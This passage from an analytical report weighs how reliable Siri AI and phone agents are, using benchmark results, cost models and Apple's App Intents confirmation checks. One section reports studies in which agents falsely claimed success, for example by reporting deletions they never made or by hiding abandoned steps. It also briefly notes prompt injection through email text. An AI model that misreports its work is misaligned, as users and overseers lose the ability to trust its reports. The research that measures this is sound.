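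Siri AI doesn't tap on screens, so one small side experiment in *iOSWorld* is especially relevant. The researchers gave the weakest of the six models, a version of Qwen3.5, functions it could call in each app instead of tapping. Its success rate rose from 13 to 25 per cent. The researchers didn't test stronger models this way, and those might gain less from functions if they already make fewer mistakes with taps.

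### How errors add up

Sharing a pair of sneakers through Siri takes several steps, and each can fail. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them work is the product of their separate chances. Five steps have a 77 per cent chance of all working if each is 95 per cent reliable, and a 95 per cent chance if each is 99 per cent reliable. The same calculation applies to repeated requests. If each request has a 90 per cent chance of success, eight in a row have a 43 per cent chance of all succeeding.

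This arithmetic shows why small errors matter, but its forecasts are often poor. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 agents on 557 tasks in simulated versions of 17 apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and Uber Eats. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 59 per cent of tasks that took a person up to five steps, 54 per cent of those that took six to ten and 28 per cent of those that took 11 or more.

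The success rate was 59 per cent for short tasks, barely fell in the middle group, and then dropped by almost half for the longest tasks. If a task with twice as many steps were like two short tasks in a row, the rate would have fallen to about 35 per cent in the middle group, so length is evidently not the only thing that makes a task hard. Every agent failed the same 29 per cent of the tasks, so those tasks must have been difficult for reasons other than bad luck at one step.

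Errors also tend to occur together. If Siri hears "speakers" instead of "sneakers", every later step may go wrong as well. In 100 requests of five steps each, 25 mistakes spread at random would make about 23 requests fail. If the mistakes came in groups of five, each within a single request, only five requests would fail, though the error rate per step would be 5 per cent in both cases.

Agents can also notice a mistake and correct it. For *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) filmed agents using ten Android apps on real phones and compared each action with a map of the app's screens. Eleven models each tried 169 tasks, once with brief instructions and once with detailed ones, for 3,718 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 64 per cent with either kind of instruction.

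Among the successful runs, 51 per cent contained a wrong turn or a loop. Agents that had left a sensible route returned to one in 56 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and recovers from 70 per cent of its mistakes, 1.5 per cent of steps end in an error it doesn't recover from. It would then complete a five-step task 93 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent if it never recovered.

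GPT-5.6 Sol recovered least often despite its high success rate. Perhaps it avoided the easy mistakes and was left with the hard ones.

Agents can recover most easily when a mistake only opens the wrong screen. Zhang and colleagues excluded payments, orders and account changes from their tasks, so the agents could generally go back. Siri AI has fewer chances to go back because it runs a whole action at once. An agent that taps through a shop's app will see the basket and the total before it reaches the payment button, but if Siri chooses the wrong ordering action and the app doesn't ask for confirmation, the app may already have sent the order to the shop.

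### When the agent should have asked

People leave out details when they talk to an assistant. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Apple, studied this in *iPrefBench* by giving agents 130 incomplete requests on the simulated iPhone from *iOSWorld*. One request was "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". An agent can find the restaurant in the owner's past reservations, but only the owner knows what time to book and how many people are coming. The agents could question a simulated owner, a language model that answered only what they asked.

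Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, carried out 92 per cent of the required operations but completed only 48 per cent of the tasks correctly. It might book a table, for example, but not the one the owner wanted. Each task had an average of 0.89 details that only the owner could supply. Opus 5 asked 0.35 questions per task, more than any other model, and obtained 44 per cent of those details.

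The researchers examined failures by two of the models. Sometimes an agent noticed that a detail was missing and guessed. One model's reasoning often included the question "should I ask?" before it guessed. At other times, the agent didn't notice that there was anything to decide. When the owner asked for a round trip without giving dates, one agent booked the dates the app had already filled in.

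Guesses may be right more often in real life than in this test. The researchers tried to choose correct answers that differed from the apps' default settings, so that agents wouldn't succeed by luck. In a real restaurant app, a default of two people will often be right, but when it is wrong, the user will still get a confirmation that looks normal.

When Claude Sonnet 5 was told to look for missing details and ask about them before starting, its success rate rose from 39 to 54 per cent. But it also asked more questions, 1.37 per task instead of 0.24, and more than half of the information it requested was unnecessary.

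Giving agents more of the owner's history made them better at working out preferences but no better at recognizing which details the history lacked. With more history, the share of details that only the owner could supply that a small Qwen model asked for fell from 34 to 21 per cent. Apple promotes Siri AI's access to personal context, which should help it find the usual restaurant but could also lead it to assume a time when it should ask.

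Agents asked more questions when they met a visible obstacle. They asked 2.3 times as many as usual when the owner's preferred option had become unavailable.

An agent that cannot ask clarifying questions has to guess what an unclear instruction means. In *AmbiBench* (2026), the phone agent AutoGLM completed 65 per cent of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones.

Vague requests also make agents less consistent, because an agent may interpret the same words differently each time. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to make the goal explicit, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed on all three attempts rose from 45 to 58 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 61 to 67 per cent. But the researchers used the grading rules to write the clearer versions, and few people speak to their phones that precisely.

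Apple is researching the problem. In *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation*, Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent on live iOS apps and let it ask about the user's preferences. During training, another model judged whether the missing information could be determined from the screen. The agent tied with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a benchmark of real iOS apps. It is a research system that taps on the screen, and the paper does not present it as part of Siri AI.

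### Failures that agents report as successes

An agent's final message can be wrong even when it sounds certain. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a Gmail task in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query allowance and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible conversation. In a Spotify task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions the user wanted but abandoned the removals, then marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions. The experiment put agents under pressure, and the Spotify agent had read a notice that threatened its future eligibility, so these cases don't show how often agents give misleading reports in ordinary use.

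Agents can also falsely report success without being pressured. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers made tasks impossible with broken tools or missing files, and some agents hid the problem and reported success. Anthropic now scores "false completion claims" in its model tests, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the faults it has found in GPT-5.6.

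*CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots, with 75 attempts for each of three setups. It gives enough detail to work out how far a user could trust a report of success.

| Setup | Successful attempts | Failed attempts | Failures reported as successes | Share of success reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 55 | 20 | 3 | 5% |
| Opus, reference setup | 37 | 38 | 13 | 27% |
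| Opus in Claude Code | 34 | 41 | 11 | 27% |

The last column matters most to a user, who sees only the agent's report. It depends on both how often the agent fails and how often it misreports a failure. The Astra agent misreported 15 per cent of its failures, but it failed so rarely that only one success report in 19 was false. Robots have to judge partly from camera images whether they have finished, which is harder than reading an app's reply. Siri is less likely to misjudge the result when an app returns a clear "order placed" or "payment declined".

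Sometimes an agent does part of the work and assumes the rest. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69 per cent of the agents' false claims overstated what they had achieved. In the largest group, 110 claims, agents presented incomplete work as complete. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and then told the user that it should "start normally".

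Success rates don't capture this difference. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that the usual tests give an agent the same mark for inventing an answer as for admitting that a tool failed. Two assistants could both have a pass^8 of 80 per cent, but one that admits its failures would be far safer to use for a prescription or a train ticket than one that invents answers.

### How far the results apply to Siri AI

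Apple appears to have published no pass^k score or comparable figure for Siri AI. Even *iPrefBench*, which Apple helped to create, reports results only for other companies' models. The percentages above don't measure Siri AI's performance, and its own figures may be higher or lower.

The success rates in these experiments may underestimate Siri AI's reliability because researchers choose tasks that current models find difficult. Comparing spending across four apps is much harder than setting an alarm, and in *iOSWorld* the best model completed 93 per cent of the single-app tasks. Some failures came from difficulty tapping controls. In one run, Opus 4.6 reached the checkout but used up its remaining steps trying to switch on a small payment control. Siri AI avoids that problem when the app provides a suitable action. Companies have also released stronger models since most of these tests.

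The trouble with missing details is more likely to apply to Siri AI, because it doesn't depend on how the agent operates the app. Siri AI sometimes asks questions, but nobody has published how often it asks when it should.

The percentages may be too high because most of these experiments used typed requests. Ray and colleagues compared text with speech on 278 customer service tasks. GPT-5 completed 85 per cent of them by text. The voice agents completed 31 to 51 per cent with clear audio, and 26 to 38 per cent with background noise and varied accents. The voice agents used different models, and part of the gap may be due to those models being weaker. They also had to hold a whole conversation while listening and speaking simultaneously, which is harder than handling one short command. Still, the drop with noise and accents fits the complaints about accents that Stinson collected and podfeet's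 poor results on walks.

*DuplexWorld* (2026) cites a successor to τ-bench in which agents' success rate on a single attempt fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when they had to guide a user through some of the steps instead of acting alone. Siri requests that need the owner to unlock the phone, choose a card and approve a payment could also fail more often. Real owners are also less patient than simulated ones and may walk off before answering a question.

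None of these experiments involved choosing between devices, which was one of Persaud's complaints.

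## Which actions to hand over, and with what checks

Users deciding which actions to hand over to Siri AI would need more than a success rate, even if Apple published one. The choice also depends on whether they would notice a mistake, whether anyone could reverse it and how much harm it would do. An assistant that gets one request in twenty wrong could still be useful for drafting messages, but few people would let it make bank transfers unsupervised.

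### Five actions compared

| Action | How the user would notice a mistake | Can anyone reverse it? | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a delivery | By opening the app, or when no parcel comes | There is nothing to reverse | A wasted afternoon at home |
| Draft a message | By reading the draft | Yes, by editing it | A few seconds |
| Send a message | From the conversation, or from a puzzled reply | Sometimes, if nobody has read it yet | Usually small, occasionally very large |
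| Book a table | From the confirmation | Usually, until the restaurant's deadline | A missed dinner or a no-show fee |
| Place an order | From the receipt or the delivery | Until the shop prepares or ships it | Up to the full price |

Drafting is the safest of the five actions because nothing happens until the user sends the draft. It is arguably safer than looking something up. Someone who is wrongly told that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday has little reason to check, and may stay at home on the wrong day.

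The type of action is only a rough guide to its risk, and sending messages is the hardest type to rank. Most misdirected messages are harmless, but one about a colleague's salary that reaches that colleague could do more damage than a mistaken pizza order.

Bookings and orders usually leave a receipt and some time to cancel, which may be hours if a bookshop has to pack a parcel but only minutes if a pizzeria is about to start cooking. The user will notice a wrong pizza within the hour, but could take weeks to notice that a table is booked for the wrong Friday.

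### When silence does harm

If Siri doesn't respond and has done nothing, the silence is annoying but usually harmless. If Siri has completed the action, the silence is harmful because a user who asks again may place a second order.

Programmers call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Turning off a light and looking up a delivery are both idempotent. Adding a carton of milk to a cart is not, but a developer can sometimes make such an action idempotent by redesigning it. For example, the command "Set milk to one carton" leaves one carton in the cart however often the user repeats it.

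A partial result is worse than no response because the user stops looking for what's missing, as the shopper with the incomplete grocery list did. If a shop's app orders seven of eight items and Siri says it has placed the order, the customer may later pay a second delivery fee for the eighth.

A message to the wrong recipient can be even worse. Someone else has read it, the sender thinks it was delivered correctly, and the intended recipient doesn't know to ask for it.

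### A simple cost model

A rough formula helps to compare these cases.

Net value = pB − K − (1 − p)(1 − q)C

In the formula, p is the success rate, B is the benefit of a successful request, K is the effort of checking a request, q is the share of errors the user catches in time, and C is the harm from an uncaught error. The last term multiplies C by the share of requests that produce an uncaught error.

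The figures in this example are illustrative, not measurements of Siri AI. Suppose Siri carries out 95 per cent of requests correctly, each success saves the user 50 cents' worth of time, and each uncaught error costs $20. Without a check, the user gains an average of 47.5 cents per request from successes and loses $1 from errors, for a net loss of about 53 cents.

If the user has to approve each action, checking takes 10 cents' worth of time and catches nine errors in ten. Errors then cost only 10 cents per request on average, and the user gains about 28 cents.

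| Cost of an uncaught error | Net value without a check | Net value with the check |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.43 gain | $0.37 gain |
| $20 | $0.53 loss | $0.28 gain |
| $500 | $24.53 loss | $2.13 loss |

With these inputs, a check is worthwhile once an error costs more than about $2.22, so ordering a takeaway needs a prompt but setting an alarm doesn't. When an error costs more than $75, even checked requests lose money on average. If a mistake in booking a flight costs $500, the user would have to catch 98.5 per cent of errors to break even, so it would be better to let Siri find the flight and leave the purchase to the user.

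The success rate matters too. Apple reportedly measured success rates of up to 80 per cent for its delayed features in 2025. At 80 per cent, the checked $20 action would lose 10 cents per request.

A single value of C does not show the differences between types of failure. Suppose that five of 100 requests fail: four are silences that cost the user 10 cents each, and one is a wrong order that costs $20. The average failure costs $4.08, and the action is worth about 27 cents even without a check. A developer needs to know these costs, as well as the 5 per cent failure rate, to tell whether the action loses money.

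The model also leaves out duplicate orders. If one order in 50 goes through but the customer gets no reply, and half of those customers ask again, one order in 100 is duplicated. At $20 each, duplicates would cost an average of 20 cents per order, most of the 28-cent gain. A confirmation prompt would do little to prevent them, because a customer who thinks the first order failed will approve the second.

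### The checks in App Intents

App Intents supports several checks, but developers have to add most of them to custom actions themselves.

| Check | Action that fits a schema | Custom action |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Siri may ask automatically, and the developer can add a prompt | The developer should add a prompt |
| Authentication | Apple sets a minimum, which the developer can make stricter | The developer chooses the level |
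| Preview of the result | Optional | Optional |
| Undo | Optional | Optional |
| Duplicate protection | The developer has to build it | The developer has to build it |

Most of the published detail dates from June, before the Developer Preview. According to Rijo (2026) in *Apple opens Siri AI to all developers*, Apple's documentation warns that both the App Intents interface and Siri's behaviour may change during the preview. Developers should check the rules again before submitting an app in spring.

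Apple's conference talk *Secure your app* (2026) explains when Siri automatically asks users to confirm an action. Before Siri runs an action, the system assesses the risk by combining a fixed rating of the action's side effects with what is happening on the device at the time. If the risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm, and if the user declines, the app's code never runs. Deleting photos or changing shared content can count as high risk. Another reason to confirm risky actions is that malicious text in an email or calendar invitation could misdirect an assistant.

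An action gets its risk rating by adopting one of Apple's schemas, and a custom ordering action has no schema to adopt. In *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, a thread on Apple's forum, an Apple engineer wrote that Siri "may automatically confirm" schema actions with side effects, and that developers can request confirmation themselves for other actions. An answer in *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* describes automatic checks without limiting them to schemas. Apple does not appear to have promised confirmation for every custom order, so a shop should assume that Siri will ask for it only if the shop's own code requests it.

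Adding a confirmation prompt takes little code. Apple's reference page, *requestConfirmation()*, advises developers to call the method before any work that "might be destructive or unsafe". If the user cancels, the app receives an error and can stop. A shop's app could ask for confirmation only when an order costs more than $30 or goes to a new address. In June, Apple also added a way for apps to declare who owns a shared item, so that the system can ask before a sensitive change. This would suit the calendar shared with colleagues.

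The confirmation prompt belongs in the action's code, because Siri may not follow written instructions in an app skill. In their talk, the engineers recommended, as a baseline, checks that work the same way every time. Their example was a tea-ordering app, built with a different Apple framework, whose code always asks the user before placing an order.

Sometimes a question is more useful than a request for approval. In Apple's example, a music app that can set timers asks the user to name a new timer if one is already running. A restaurant's app could likewise ask "For how many people?" when the user hasn't said, instead of guessing two and asking for approval.

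An app can require the user to unlock the device before an action runs. The developer reference *app intents ref* lists three settings: always allowed, authentication required, and authentication required on the local device. Developers choose the setting for a custom action. An action that uses a schema has a minimum setting, and Apple's tools won't build an app that weakens it. Authentication can stop a stranger from ordering on a locked phone, but it can't help an owner whose request Siri has misunderstood.

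Developers can add buttons to the panel where Siri shows an action's details. For an order, the panel should show the items, the address and the total. Customers need longer to check these details if they have to listen to them, which raises K.

Apps can also let users undo an action. Unlike confirmation, undo takes up the user's time only when something has gone wrong. In the $20 example, an action with undo and no prompt is worth more than one with a prompt if users notice and reverse at least 80 per cent of errors in time. That seems plausible for a calendar entry that appears on the screen, but much less so for a takeaway that the kitchen has started to cook.

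An action can also run out of time halfway. *App Intents in iOS 27* describes a 30-second limit on background work, which a large sync used to exceed. Apps can now ask for more time and report their progress. A separate option lets them clean up after a cancellation or a timeout. For example, a restaurant's app could refund a deposit if it had charged the money but not yet reserved the table.

**Duplicate protection.** Apple's list of changes to App Intents includes undo and clean-up but no protection against running an action twice. Shops often give each order a unique number so that their server can ignore a second copy. This works when software resends the same order, but not when a customer asks Siri again, because that creates a new order with a new number.

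To catch a duplicate order, the shop has to compare the request with recent orders and ask, for example, "You ordered the same pizza three minutes ago. Do you want another?" Refusing the second order outright would be a mistake, because some customers do want two pizzas.

Some developers want Apple to do more of this work. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked whether an action can declare its own level of risk, whether Siri keeps a record of its actions, and what happens when a task fails partway. An Apple engineer replied that the session covered another framework and suggested asking on the main forums. In *Enhancement*, another forum post, a developer asked for a system-wide check before every action. The check could allow the action, warn the user, require confirmation or block the action, and it would leave a receipt on the device.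 The developer's reasons included unlimited retries and payments.

### Whether people read the prompts

The value of a confirmation depends on q, the share of errors it catches. People often approve prompts without reading them, which lowers q. Android phones used to list an app's permissions before installing it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found that only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to the list, both in an online survey and in a smaller laboratory study.

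If users caught only half of the errors in the $20 example, the checked action would lose about 13 cents instead of gaining 28. Users would need to catch at least 62.5 per cent of the errors for the action to break even.

A better assistant could make this problem worse. When Siri is right 95 per cent of the time, one prompt in 20 contains an error. At 99 per cent, one in 100 does, and users have less reason to look closely. If that led them to catch 50 per cent of errors instead of 90 per cent, one request in 200 would end in an uncaught error, the same rate as before.

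But people don't ignore every prompt, and how often they do evidently depends on the prompt's design and subject. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's. They clicked through no more than about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings in either browser.

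A prompt about an order is also easier to judge than a browser warning or a list of permissions. Most people know how many pizzas they asked for, but few can tell whether a website's security certificate is sound.

The best way to keep users from approving prompts out of habit is to reserve prompts for costly actions. Someone who makes 30 requests a day would see about 900 prompts a month if Siri confirmed everything, but perhaps ten if it confirmed only orders and payments. Those ten would be easier to take seriously. No published study appears to show how often Siri AI's users read its prompts, so developers who run trials should include some deliberate errors and count how many the testers catch.

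### Who pays for a mistaken order

Apple has published little about which actions to hand over to Siri AI, or with what checks. On 4 November, Rijo reported that Apple had not yet released the terms and usage policies for apps that use the preview's features. These terms may settle some questions about responsibility, but Apple has not said which.

The existing agreements offer limited help. In *Are there specific developer integration terms or agreements for Siri*, a developer whose app would let employees do things such as request time off wrote that the company's lawyers wanted to see the terms for Siri integrations. The only reference the developer had found in Apple's developer agreements was Section J of the Apple Developer Program License Agreement, the main contract between Apple and developers.

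Apple revised that contract on 8 June, as AppleMagazine reported. According to a summary on thenote.app, the revision clarifies indemnification, a promise to cover another party's losses. The summary does not mention mistaken orders, and a clause about losses between Apple and a developer would not necessarily determine who refunds a customer for a mistaken pizza order.

Most customers will probably complain to the shop first, because it took their money. The shop will see an order from a signed-in customer and may be unable to tell whether the customer misspoke, Siri misheard or the shop's own code chose the wrong item. The shop would be wise to record what the confirmation showed and when the customer approved it. This could help resolve the dispute, though an approval doesn't prove that the customer read the prompt.

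Until Apple publishes its terms, a shop that plans to take orders through Siri should decide how it will handle mistakes and budget for the cost. A company that gives refunds without argument takes on part of C, which leaves its customers with less to lose and gives the company more reason to build a good check.

### Starting now or waiting

One reason to start early is that many developers will have to do the work anyway. Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026) reported that Apple is retiring SiriKit, its older framework for connecting apps to Siri, and that developers have two to three years to move to App Intents. Actions they build for Siri AI can also work in Shortcuts and Spotlight, so the work has some value even if Siri proves unreliable.

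Starting early also leaves time for testing before App Store submissions open in spring. Developers can already get feedback on their code from the Siri Integration Advisor tool, according to AI Strides' *Apple opens Siri AI app integrations to developers* (2026). A team that finds a confusing action description in December can fix it before customers see it.

Apple's own argument to developers is that more customers can discover and use their apps "just by asking". But Rijo notes that Apple gave no figures for how many people use Siri AI or how many of their requests reach other companies' apps. Without those figures, a small developer can't yet tell whether an ordering action would bring in ten sales a month or a thousand.

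The case for waiting is strongest for orders and payments. Apple may still change how Siri behaves, and Apple's terms are missing. AI Strides found no independent measurements of how reliably Siri handles the new integrations. Developers who wait may also get a new schema, which could bring automatic confirmations and testing by Apple.

European developers have another reason to wait. In *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, Noel133708 asked Apple how to test confirmations and error handling on real iPhones and iPads for customers in supported countries. Simulators and automated tests cover only parts of this. An Apple engineer replied with a link to a form for interoperability requests, but didn't provide a way to test on real devices.

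The arguments for waiting are weaker for some actions than for others. A restaurant could start now with one action that looks up a reservation and another that prepares a booking for the customer to confirm with a tap. Confirming is slightly less convenient, but it lets the customer check the date, time and number of people before the booking reaches the restaurant.

Letting Siri complete orders without any check should come much later, if at all. If a successful order brings a benefit of 50 cents and an error costs $20, unchecked orders are worthwhile only when more than about 97.6 per cent succeed. By the Wilson interval, a developer would need about 154 successful test orders in a row, worded as customers would word them, to be reasonably confident of that rate.
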